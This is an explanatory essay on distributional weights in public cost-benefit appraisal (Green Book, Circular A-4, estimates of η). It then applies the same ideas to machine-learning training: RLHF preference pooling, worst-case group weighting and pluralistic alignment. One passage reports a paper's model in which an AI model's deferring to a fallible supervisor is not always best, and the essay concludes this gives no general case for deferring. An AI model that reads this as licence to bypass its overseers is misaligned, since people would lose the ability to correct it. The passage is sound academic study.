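To count everyone's welfare equally, an analyst has to multiply each person's pounds by v. The usual assumption is that when income rises by 1%, v falls by about η%, where η (the Greek letter eta) is the same at every income. For someone with income y, v is then proportional to 1/y^η. Dividing by the value of a pound at some reference income, such as the national median, gives the usual weight:

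(reference income ÷ own income)^η.

This is the earlier formula for constant inequality aversion, applied to income instead of welfare.

The weight is exact only for small changes. If η is 1 and a grant raises a household's income from half the reference income to the reference income, the weight falls from 2 to 1 as income rises, and averages about 1.39.

Only the ratios of the weights matter, so the choice of reference income does not affect whether a project passes unless the analyst leaves some items unweighted. If she weights the benefits but not the public spending, she is assuming that the taxpayers who fund it have about the reference income.

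### A project that depends on η

Suppose a project gives 100 to households at half the reference income and costs 600 to households at twice the reference income. The weights are 2^η and 1/2^η, so the project passes when 100 × 2^η is at least 600/2^η, or 4^η ≥ 6. The switching value of η is ln 6/ln 4, or about 1.29. The table also covers a project with the same benefits and a cost of 150.

| η | Weight at half the reference income | Weight at twice the reference income | Net result, cost of 600 | Net result, cost of 150 |
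|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −500 | −50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | −100 | +125 |
| 1.25 | 2.38 | 0.42 | −14 | +175 |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 0.41 | +3 | +185 |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | 0.38 | +37 | +207 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 0.35 | +71 | +230 |

If officials agree only that η is between 1 and 1.5, they cannot rank the first project against the status quo. The cheaper project passes at every value in this range, although it fails when η is 0. A pound for the poorer households is worth between 4 and 8 pounds for the richer ones over this range, so a project with these benefits always passes if it costs up to 400 and always fails if it costs more than 800.

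With three or more income groups, checking only the ends of the range can miss a reversal, as it could for inequality aversion. A project that costs poorer households 100 and richer households 620, and gives 500 to households at the reference income, fails at both 1 and 1.5 but passes between about 1.19 and 1.45. This happens only when a project is close to breaking even.

### Leaving the weight unknown

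Partha Dasgupta, Stephen Marglin and Amartya Sen made an early case for switching values in *Guidelines for Project Evaluation* (1972), which they wrote for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). Analysts often have no official weight to use, since ministers may never have settled on one and may find it hard to name a number in the abstract. The guidelines recommend treating such weights as unknowns and calculating the weight at which each project would just break even. Ministers then choose between concrete projects.

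Ministers' choices then supply evidence about the weights. Ministers who approve the project costing 600 act as if η is at least 1.29. If they then reject a similar project costing 700, they act as if η is at most 1.40. The next analyst can start with a range of 1.29 to 1.40. Bezembinder and van Acker criticized Sen's model on the grounds that society has no record of earlier choices from which to work out the weights, and this procedure would create one.

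However, the record may be misleading. A minister who approves an expensive road in a poor district may care about equality or may want to win the next election there, and the implied η is the same either way. The procedure works best if ministers know what weight each decision implies and have to defend it.

### What governments recommend

HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, updated in February 2026, sets the current rules for appraising public spending in the UK. To calculate a weight, analysts adjust household incomes for household size and make-up, divide the national median by the median of the affected group, and raise the result to the power η, which is set at 1.3. They must show the weighted figures next to the unweighted ones. The Treasury expects them to estimate effects on people's welfare when a proposal aims to redistribute or has highly significant distributional effects.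 For minor effects, a description is enough. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes the new edition's stronger encouragement to use weights. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* reviews a method for applying the weights to the department's own projects.

The Treasury uses a lower η to compare people living at different times than to compare people alive today. Future benefits count for less partly because future people will probably be richer, and HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* sets η at 1 for this adjustment. If everyone becomes twice as rich, the adjustment gives a future pound a weight of 0.5, whereas a pound for someone with twice the median income today has a weight of 0.41, based on an η of 1.3.

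In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend 1.25 for both purposes, with a plausible range of 1 to 1.5 for each. Lowering the value from 1.3 to 1.25 would reverse the verdict on the project costing 600. Their recommendations are not Treasury policy. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) includes the Treasury's formal response, which analysts should check before changing the value they use.

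Circular A-4 is the US Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies on how to analyse regulations. The November 2023 revision used the same formula, with the US median as the reference income and an η of 1.4. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) explains that the weights were a new option for agencies.

According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to all remaining final rules from January 2025, and OMB rescinded it in February 2025. Kenkel notes that an executive order from the new administration restored the 2003 version, under which agencies describe distributional effects separately from the main sum. In April, OMB's director revoked a related circular on federal programmes, which had contained the same weights, and reinstated its 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission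 and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

Lyn Squire and Herman van der Tak recommended income-based weights in *Economic Analysis of Projects*, which the World Bank published in 1975, but the Bank never used them routinely in its appraisals. Germany's environment agency has applied similar weights across countries when estimating climate damage, so that a loss in a poor country counts for more than a loss of the same size in Germany.

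### Estimating how fast the value of income falls

The Treasury's supplementary guidance cites three values for η: 1.0 from the 2003 Green Book, 1.3 from Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell in 2008, and 1.5 from Ben Groom and David Maddison in 2018. Groom and Maddison pooled UK estimates that varied considerably by method. Life-satisfaction surveys gave about 1.3, income tax about 1.5 and insurance about 2.2.

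The tax method assumes that governments set income tax so that everyone gives up the same amount of welfare. Let a be the share of a person's whole income that goes in tax, and m the tax rate on the last pound. If someone earns a pound more, the welfare it would have added before tax must equal the welfare that the remaining 1 − m pounds add after tax, or the sacrifice would change. This gives

η = ln(1 − m)/ln(1 − a).

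In England, the first £12,570 of income is free of tax, the rate on the next £37,700 is 20%, and the rate above that is 40% for most people. Someone who earns £40,000 pays 13.7% of it in income tax and 20% on the last pound, so η is about 1.5. For someone who earns £60,000, the figures are 19.1% and 40%, and η is about 2.4. Because the same tax schedule implies different values at different incomes, researchers have to average them. The method also assumes that the schedule was meant to impose equal sacrifice. If Parliament raised the top rate because it needed the money, researchers using the formula would still count the increase as a judgement about welfare.

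A more direct way to estimate η is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, often on a scale from 0 to 10, and compare the answers across incomes. Under the formula, each doubling of income adds 2^(1 − η) times as much satisfaction as the one before, so the gains are equal if η is 1. If going from £20,000 to £40,000 adds 0.40 points and going from £40,000 to £80,000 adds 0.33, η is about 1.28. Layard and his colleagues used six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. Their estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined value of 1.26.

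The estimates from the six surveys agree closely, but they all depend on the assumption that equal steps on the satisfaction scale represent equal gains in welfare. If people who are already at 8 are reluctant to give a 9 however much better their lives get, satisfaction will flatten out at high incomes even if welfare does not, and the estimates of η will be too high. Even this narrow range of estimates leaves the project costing 600 unranked, because its switching value of 1.29 lies between the lowest and the highest.

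The third method estimates η from choices under risk. Suppose someone with an income of £40,000 has an even chance of losing half of it. Under expected utility theory, the most she would pay for full insurance is about £11,700 if η is 1, £12,500 if it is 1.5 and £13,300 if it is 2. A difference of £800 in what she would pay therefore changes the estimate of η by 0.5. People also buy insurance because they dislike worry or misjudge the odds, and both can raise the estimate, though neither is evidence of how much good an extra pound does them.

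The methods disagree mainly because they measure different things: what past governments did, how people rate their lives, and how people feel about risk. More data would make each estimate more precise but would not make them agree. An official also has to decide whether η describes only how fast the benefit of extra income falls as income rises, or also includes extra priority for people who are worse off, in which case no survey of life satisfaction can determine its value. The Treasury describes its 1.3 as an estimate of how fast the benefit falls, while Freeman and Groom call the same number an inequality aversion parameter.

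The *Technical Annexes* to the *Green Book Discount Rate Review* warn officials against acting like philosopher-kings by choosing ethical parameters themselves and then hiding the choice in a formula. They treat expert opinion as evidence and argument, without political authority, and say officials should publish their reasons and the disagreements that remain. This advice concerns discounting but applies equally well to income weights.

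### Should taxes do the redistributing?

Kenkel objects that OMB's draft departed from standard cost–benefit analysis, which assesses efficiency. It counts a project as efficient if the people who gain could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead, even if they never do. Sen answers arguments of this kind by saying that the possibility of compensation is little comfort to the losers if nobody pays it. If the losers are compensated, they are no longer losers, and the Pareto criterion is enough.

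A better argument for leaving out the weights is that taxes and benefits can often help poor households more cheaply. The project costing 600 delivers 100 to them. Suppose a tax-and-benefit transfer from richer to poorer households would lose half the money because people would work less or avoid the tax. The government would then have to take only 200 from the richer households to deliver the same 100. The poorer households would do as well as under the project and the richer ones would keep 400 more, so the transfer is better whatever the value of η.

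Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1979 that distributional aims should affect taxes but not the choice of projects. The fact that taxes discourage work doesn't justify redistributing through projects instead, because projects can also discourage work. A family that loses a cheap bus pass when its income rises has less reason to earn more, just as it would under a higher tax.

But the comparison shows only that the transfer is better than the project. If nobody is going to change the tax system, the official has to compare the project with doing nothing. A transport department cannot raise income tax, and its project may be the only help the poorer households will get.

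The argument also counts against unweighted sums. The cheaper project takes 150 from the richer households to deliver 100, while the transfer takes 200 to deliver the same amount, yet the project fails under an unweighted sum. Someone who wants to redistribute through taxes should therefore weight the poorer households' gains by what it would cost to deliver them that way, which here means a weight of 2 relative to the richer households. Nathaniel Hendren estimated such weights for the United States in 2020 and found that gains to the poor should count 1.5 to 2 times as much as gains to the rich. With a ratio in this range, the project costing 600 fails by a wide margin, and the one costing 150 at least breaks even.

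Ministers can use Hendren's weights to judge whether a project is a cheap way to redistribute, given the existing tax system, or weights based on η to judge whether it would do more good than harm if the tax system stays as it is. Analysts should state which question they are answering, since the two sets of weights can differ by a factor of 3 or more.

### Property and lives

*Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* objects that OMB's weights could cause large inefficiencies when agencies apply them to property. With an η of 1.4, a household at twice the median income has a weight of 0.38. A flood barrier that saves such households $100,000 of damage therefore counts as a $38,000 benefit. If it costs taxpayers at the median income $50,000, it fails the cost-benefit test, although the owners would gladly pay that much.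 This is a good reason to charge the owners. Their payment would get the same weight as their benefit and count as $19,000, so the barrier would pass.

The same article raises a harder problem about safety. Agencies value a lower risk of death by what people would pay for it, and richer people would pay more. If this amount rises in proportion to income, then at twice the median income the value doubles and the weight falls to 0.38, so preventing a death counts for 76% as much as it does at the median. At half the median income, it counts for 132%. OMB avoided this by assuming that the two effects cancel exactly, so that every life has the same value. According to the article, the evidence on what people would pay does not support this assumption. But an agency can value all lives equally on principle. The case for income weights is that an extra dollar matters less to the rich, which does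 not imply that their lives matter less.

### Who gains, and who picks the numbers

Analysts often know less about who gains from a project than about η. Suppose the poorer households are tenants, and when the project improves their street, their landlords raise the rent and capture 40 of the 100. If the landlords have twice the reference income, the switching value of the project costing 600 rises from 1.29 to 1.61, so it now fails for every η from 1 to 1.5. The switching value of the project costing 150 rises only from 0.29 to 0.44, so it still passes. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* also discusses modelling and data problems in this kind of work.

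Small errors in income matter too. If the poorer group's income is between 45% and 55% of the reference and η is 1.3, its weight could be between 2.17 and 2.82. If the income is known to be exactly half the reference but η could be between 1.2 and 1.4, the weight ranges only from 2.30 to 2.64. Using one income for a whole group can also understate its weight. If half of the group has a quarter of the reference income and the other half has three quarters, the average weight is 3.76, while the weight at the group's median income is 2.46.

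These problems are a good reason to report weighted results with caution, but they don't support going back to the unweighted sum. Analysts who give everyone a weight of 1 don't need to know who gains, but only because they assume that a gain counts the same whoever receives it.

Critics also worry that an agency could manipulate the appraisal to get a project approved, either by choosing a high η or by drawing a group's boundaries so that it looks poorer. The *Technical Annexes* quote Lucas (2023), who argues that relying on such models effectively hands "an important part of the decision-making process to analysts" with limited accountability. An official value of η prevents the first kind of manipulation, and a rule for defining groups before anyone sees the results would reduce the second. The unweighted sum is harder to manipulate, but someone must still be accountable for choosing it.

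American experts were divided. OMB asked nine peer reviewers to comment on its draft, and *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) concludes from their comments that they mostly agreed that basic parts of the new distributional analysis were ill-advised. Equitable Growth supported the option to use weights, arguing that an extra dollar matters less to richer people.

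### Reporting one value or a range

Both governments chose a single value of η. HM Treasury suggests testing how the results change with the group's income, but does not suggest testing values of η other than 1.3. Freeman and Groom publish a range but recommend one number from it. They also want the Treasury to stop asking for sensitivity tests on the discount rate, because they think a present value should reflect the Treasury's single best view of social welfare.

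Using a single value of η makes appraisals from different departments comparable. But the project costing 600 shows a gain of 3 when η is 1.3 and a loss of 14 when η is 1.25, and nobody can estimate η well enough to choose between these values. A minister who reads an appraisal that reports only the gain of 3 cannot tell that a slightly lower η would turn it into a loss.

Printing the unweighted result as well doesn't solve the problem, because that result uses a value of 0, far outside the plausible range. A minister who approves only projects that pass on both figures will reject the one costing 150, even though it passes at every value from 1 to 1.5. A project can also pass on both figures but fail at some plausible values. For example, one that gives richer households 700 and costs poorer ones 100 passes at 0 and 1.3 but fails at 1.5.

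Averaging the results over the range raises the scaling problem described earlier, because the average depends on the reference income. If 1 and 1.5 are equally likely, the project costing 600 has an average loss of about 15 when the reference income is the median, but exactly zero when it is the richer households' income.

Reporting a switching value for η would avoid these difficulties with almost no extra work, since HM Treasury already requires analysts to calculate switching values for the preferred option. For projects like the two in the table, a switching value below 1 means that the project passes for every plausible η, and one above 1.5 means that it fails for every plausible η. If the switching value is between 1 and 1.5, the result depends on which plausible η is used, and keeping things as they are also needs a defence. Ministers can ask for a better estimate of who gains, or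 for a cheaper design, since cutting the cost from 600 to 400 would make the project pass for every plausible η. A minister who approves the project as it stands should be willing to defend the view that a pound for the poorer households is worth at least six for the richer ones.

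## Machine learning systems that serve people with uncertain weights

Officials who apply distributional weights have to write them down. A company that trains one model on many people's data also weights those people, but often nobody has chosen the weights. Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its average loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are. If one group supplies 90% of the examples, that group's average loss has a weight of 0.9 in the overall average.

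These shares can be accidental. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, consider systems that train a central model on data that stays on people's phones. Which phones take part may depend on which are charging or online. The data may also come mainly from expensive phones popular with software engineers, while most eventual users own cheaper ones.

### Weights hidden in preference data

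Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. The model gives each response a number, called a reward, and a larger gap between two rewards means that people are more likely to prefer the response with the higher one. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

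Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues show in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) that a reward model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons learns an average of the groups' choices, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from a group that prefers response A to response B 90% of the time, and the rest come from a group that prefers A only 10% of the time. In the pooled data, A wins 74% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that the second stage of training can magnify small errors in the first. In this example, with a weak penalty for departing from the original model (a coefficient of 0.1 in the usual formula), a model that initially gave A and B equally often would end up giving A more than 99.9% of the time.

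Chakraborty and colleagues tested a pooled reward model on two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, worse than chance.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling does not recover a neutral human preference and can act as a hidden social welfare function. Pooling also does not necessarily maximise total welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers small changes in how much each source of training data counts. Standard RLHF guarantees only that the welfare effects of these changes average to zero, whereas maximising total welfare requires the effect to be zero for every source.

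### Training for the worst weighting

Developers who don't trust the implicit weights can use a weight set instead. Mohri and colleagues propose choosing the model whose highest weighted loss, over all the weightings in the set, is as low as possible. In terms of benefits, this means maximising the lowest weighted average, which is the worst-case score from the evening bus example. The training loop has three steps:

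1. Measure the current model's average loss for each group.
2. Raise the weights of groups with high losses and lower the others, without leaving the weight set.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted average loss under the new weights, then return to the first step.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, multiply each group's weight by a number that grows exponentially with its loss, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.7 and 0.3, one update with a step size of 1 raises the first group's weight to 0.60. If the losses don't change, a second update raises it to 0.69. The weight keeps rising until the model improves for that group or it reaches its upper limit.

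If the weights have no limits, the worst weighting puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the developers are training for the worst-served group. An example from Mohri and colleagues shows how much worse this can make predictions for everyone else. One group's outcome is always 1, the other's is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the model cannot tell which group a person belongs to. With equal amounts of data from each group, pooled training gives 1 a probability of 75%, while worst-case training gives it 50%.

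| | Loss for the predictable group | Loss for the coin-toss group |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Worst-case training | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Best possible for that group alone | 0 | 0.69 |

Mohri and colleagues use the example to show that pooled training can do worse on the worst-case measure even with unlimited data. But the predictable group loses almost three times as much as the other group gains. It is also unclear which group pooled training serves worse, because the coin-toss group has the higher loss but the predictable group is further from the lowest loss it could have. Developers therefore need to decide what counts as bad service before they use a training loop to correct it.

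A wide weight set also makes the results less reliable. In the guarantee that Mohri and colleagues prove, moving the weights away from the groups' shares of the data has the same effect as having fewer examples. Of the 32,561 people in one of their datasets, 413 have doctorates. Giving that group a weight of 0.5 weakens the guarantee about as much as cutting the dataset to 1,630 people. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that when the weights are free, the guarantee depends on the client with the fewest examples, and a phone typically has only a few hundred. Mohri and colleagues suggest weighting clusters of clients instead.

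### What the early experiments found

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Mohri and colleagues predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, treating those with and without doctorates as two groups. Sagawa and colleagues used the other three tasks.

| Task | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, worst-case training | Average, standard training | Average, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
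| Predicting income | 69.6 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 80.1 |
| Telling waterbirds from land birds | 63.7 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 93.5 |
| Identifying blond hair | 47.8 | 88.9 | 94.9 | 92.9 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 66.4 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

The large gains for birds and hair came from correcting misleading associations. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed waterbirds on land, so a model could do well on average by relying on the background. In these tasks, one model can classify every group correctly. When people want different things from a model, as with pooled preferences, there may be no model that satisfies everyone, so these gains are weak evidence about conflicts of interest.

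Worst-case training also failed in some conditions. Large neural networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, and once every group's loss is close to zero, changing the weights makes no difference. In the hair task, both methods then reached only 41.1% accuracy for the worst group on new photographs. Sagawa and colleagues got the gains in the table by stopping training early or penalising complex models.

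Chakraborty and colleagues applied the worst-case rule to preferences. Their method assigns each user to the reward model that best explains that user's choices, refits the reward models, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and trains the language model for that group. In one test, the resulting model beat the original in 57.8% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 55.6% by the second's. With a single reward model, and the first group outnumbering the second ten to one, the figures were 56.0% and 45.0%. GPT-4 judged the comparisons on only 50 prompts, so the gain for the minority is more convincing than the small difference for the majority.

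### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, compared three rules for combining the rewards of different groups. They trained three small language models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to match the survey answers of different countries or demographic groups. One rule averaged the groups' rewards, another used only the lowest, and the third gave more weight to groups that the model had served badly in earlier rounds. The third rule improved the worst group's result by up to 28% compared with averaging. In most configurations, it also gave better overall results than using only the lowest reward.

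The third rule implicitly bounds the ratio between two groups' weights. Each group has a running score between 0 and 1, and a group whose score is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times its weight. A difference of 0.3 multiplies the weight by 20, and the largest possible difference multiplies it by about 22,000. Srewa and colleagues set the parameter that controls this to 0.1, but it would have to be about 1.44 to guarantee that the ratio never exceeds 2. The targets were another model's predictions of how each group would answer, rather than new answers from people. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also found adaptive weights the fairest, but it too covered only multiple-choice questions.

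*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) studies votes on LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly chosen groups of voters favoured different models 42% to 47% of the time, compared with about 50% for an even split. The paper then constructs lotteries that choose among models at random and do well over a range of group weights. Widening the range improved the win rate for the worst-served group, with a modest loss for the best-served groups. It also spread the probability over a small set of models instead of one.

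Developers can also apply the worst-case rule while a model generates a response. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that recalculates the worst-case weights at each step, so developers can change the range of weights without retraining the model.

### How the bounds decide the outcome

Suppose a developer can keep the current policy (the rule by which a system responds) or replace it with P or Q. The developer accepts any weight from 0.4 to 0.7 for group one and gives the rest to group two.

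| Policy | Group one | Group two | Score, weight 0.4 | Score, weight 0.7 | Worst score with free weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.645 | 0.6 |
| Baseline | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both P and Q beat the baseline under every permitted weighting. Neither ranks above the other, because P is better when group one's weight is above about 0.45 and Q is better when it is below. The worst-case rule picks P, whose lowest score is 0.66, compared with 0.645 for Q. If the weights are unrestricted, the rule picks Q, which has the same lowest score as the baseline but is better for group two.

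The outcome therefore depends on the bounds, and a small change in them can reverse it. Reducing the lower limit from 0.4 to 0.36 lowers P's worst score to 0.644, so the rule switches to Q. A developer who reports only that the system is "robust" leaves out the most important judgement, which is the choice of bounds. Mohri and colleagues allow for any weight set in their theory, but left the weights unrestricted in all their experiments.

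*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) suggests mixing the average loss with the worst group's loss, because worst-case training can hurt average performance. This limits the weights, since it is the same as worst-case training over a smaller weight set, the one Foster and colleagues used to test the Human Development Index. If two groups have equal official weights and the worst group's loss makes up 30% of the mixture, each group's weight can range from 0.35 to 0.65.

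### A system that keeps the ranking incomplete

A system could instead use the intersection ranking and act only on what every weighting supports. It would rule out the baseline but not choose between P and Q. It could then ask someone whether group one's weight should be above 0.45, defer to a person or committee, or offer both policies.

Ranking options under a range of weights requires developers to keep each group's results separate, because they cannot apply a new range of weights to a reward that has already been pooled. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) separates the statistical task of learning each party's preferences from the normative choice of how to combine them.

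Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense, because theorems in population ethics seem to show that every formal ranking of outcomes for a population violates strong moral intuitions. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that current AI agents cannot tell incommensurable options from equal ones, and would find it hard to resolve such cases even if they could. The first problem is manageable if developers supply a set of weights, since a linear programme can then find the unranked pairs. The second remains, because the programme cannot provide a reason to choose one option in a pair over the other.

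*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any system that acts must eventually pick one policy, by using a hidden weighting, choosing arbitrarily or deferring to people, and that deferring on every decision does not scale. It also claims that some conflicts of value have no right weighting. That may be true, but some weightings can still be wrong, as in the example of Nero's fire, and a weight set can exclude them. The objection that deferring on every decision does not scale is more serious.

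*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a simple model to examine when an AI assistant should defer to a supervisor. The assistant can act at once, do nothing or defer, and it rejects an option only if another is definitely better. If the supervisor is fully rational, deferring is never definitely worse. If the supervisor makes mistakes, deferring is always worse for an assistant with no uncertainty, but for an uncertain assistant the answer depends on the case. Most real systems would be uncertain and have supervisors who make mistakes, so the model provides no general argument for deferring.

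While it waits for an answer about the weights, the system should provisionally adopt P or Q, since either would be better than the baseline. If the weights add up to 1, P falls short of the better policy by at most 0.03 in weighted welfare, while Q could fall short by 0.135. The operator should therefore use P without asking if getting an answer would take money or effort worth more than 0.03. One answer about the weights can also settle the choice between many other pairs of policies, so asking about weights usually takes less effort than asking about each decision.

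None of these papers documents a deployed system that keeps an incomplete ranking and defers on unranked pairs. They support the design with proofs, arguments and experiments on parts of it.

### Offering several policies

If group one could use P while group two used Q, group one would get 0.9 and group two would get 0.75, and nobody would need to weigh one group against the other. A language model can often give different users different answers, which may avoid the conflict that arises when both groups must share one option, such as a bus route.

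*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three such designs. An Overton system presents the range of reasonable answers, a steerable one follows a chosen perspective, and a distributional one gives answers in the proportions found in a population. The survey also recommends that developers specify whose judgements define success. Separate policies don't remove the conflict when one user's answer affects other people, or when there is only one thing to allocate, such as a donated heart.

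Training a separate policy for every weighting would be expensive, so researchers have looked for small portfolios of policies. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) covers the welfare functions with constant inequality aversion discussed earlier, which range from the utilitarian average to the welfare of the worst-off person. A portfolio is good enough if, for every function in this family, at least one of its policies achieves a chosen fraction of the best possible score. Among the earlier distributions, (2, 2, 15) sometimes scores lower than (1, 8, 8), but never by more than about 2%. A developer who accepts a 3% shortfall therefore needs only the first of the two.

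Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, apply the idea to language models that must balance aims such as helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. Their algorithm lays out a grid of weights, trains new policies only where needed, and removes unnecessary ones. They prove that the resulting portfolio contains a nearly optimal policy for every weighting and give an upper limit on its size. In experiments, it generally came closer to the best scores than portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights.

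The fraction of the best score that a portfolio achieves depends on which score counts as zero. In the example with P and Q, P always achieves at least 95% of the best score, so a portfolio with a 5% tolerance could leave out Q. But if scores are measured as improvements on the baseline, P achieves only two thirds of the best result when group one's weight is 0.4. Before dropping a policy, developers should check how much of the available improvement the people who prefer it would lose.

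### Rewards without a common unit

Unlike the scores for P and Q, rewards learned from people's choices can't be compared between groups. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that choices identify only differences in reward, so developers can add any constant to a group's rewards without changing how well the rewards fit the data. Adding 0.1 to all of group one's scores raises P's worst score to 0.70 and Q's to 0.715, so the worst-case rule switches from P to Q. The intersection ranking does not change, because it uses only differences.

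The unit of reward is a problem for both rules. In the standard reward model, a reward gap of 1.1 means people choose the better response 75% of the time. This unit is similar to the just-noticeable differences that Edgeworth proposed to count, and it has the same weakness. If a group chooses one response 60% of the time, the reward gap is about 0.4. The pooled choices are the same whether the group's members are nearly indifferent or 60% of them care intensely about one response and 40% about the other.

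*Policy Aggregation* (2024) points out that rewards inferred from behaviour have no common unit, so it favours methods that don't need one. These methods avoid arbitrary comparisons between people, but they can't give more weight to someone who has more at stake.

Developers often choose a unit by normalising. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes each stakeholder's views by a list of weights on different criteria, scales every list to the same Euclidean length and averages them. It acknowledges that one could instead make each list add up to 1. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about expected survival, while another cares equally about survival and time on the waiting list. Survival then counts 3 times as much as waiting time in the average if each list adds up to 1, but about 2.4 times as much if the lists have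 equal length. A patient who scores 1 point higher on waiting time and 0.37 lower on survival than another would get the heart only if the lists have equal length.

Developers can widen the weight set to cover every normalisation they cannot rule out, or ask people directly how their gains and losses compare with other people's. Collecting more comparisons of the kind they already have won't help.

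### Exaggeration and large populations

Asking people how much they have at stake gives them a reason to exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no labeller can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. It also defines a weaker version that allows a limited incentive to misreport. The worst-case rule in the example doesn't meet the strict definition. If group two reports that P gives it 0.45 instead of 0.5, P's worst score falls to 0.63 and the rule picks Q.

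The intersection ranking is harder to manipulate in this case. Group two would have to report less than 0.05 for P for Q to rank above it under every weighting. But a report of 0.3 would leave P unranked against the baseline, so a group can still block a change by exaggerating its losses. Adaptive weights give groups another incentive to misreport. Under the rule that Srewa and colleagues tested, a group that lowered its running score by 0.1 would multiply its weight by 2.7 relative to the others.

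In a system with millions of users, unrestricted weights would leave almost every pair of policies unranked, because one person's loss is enough to prevent a ranking when others gain. If each of 1,000 people has an independent 1% chance of losing from a change, the probability that nobody loses is about 0.004%. If the ratio between any two people's weights is bounded, the number of people matters much less than the ratio of total gains to total losses. At a bound of 2, a change that gives one point to 70% of people and takes one point from the other 30% is an improvement, whether there are a thousand people or a billion. If the split is 60% to 40%, the change is unranked.

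Small adjustments are harder to rank. Once developers have tuned a model to maximise some weighted average, any further small change brings almost equal weighted gains and losses, because otherwise the model could still improve. If the weight set extends in every direction around those weights, nearly all such changes will be unranked. A system that asked about every unranked pair would ask about almost every minor update. Developers could decide minor updates using a fixed weighting from the middle of the range, and ask only about choices like P against Q, where each group has much more to gain or lose. They would also need to compare the model with earlier versions periodically, because many small updates can add up to a large loss for one group.
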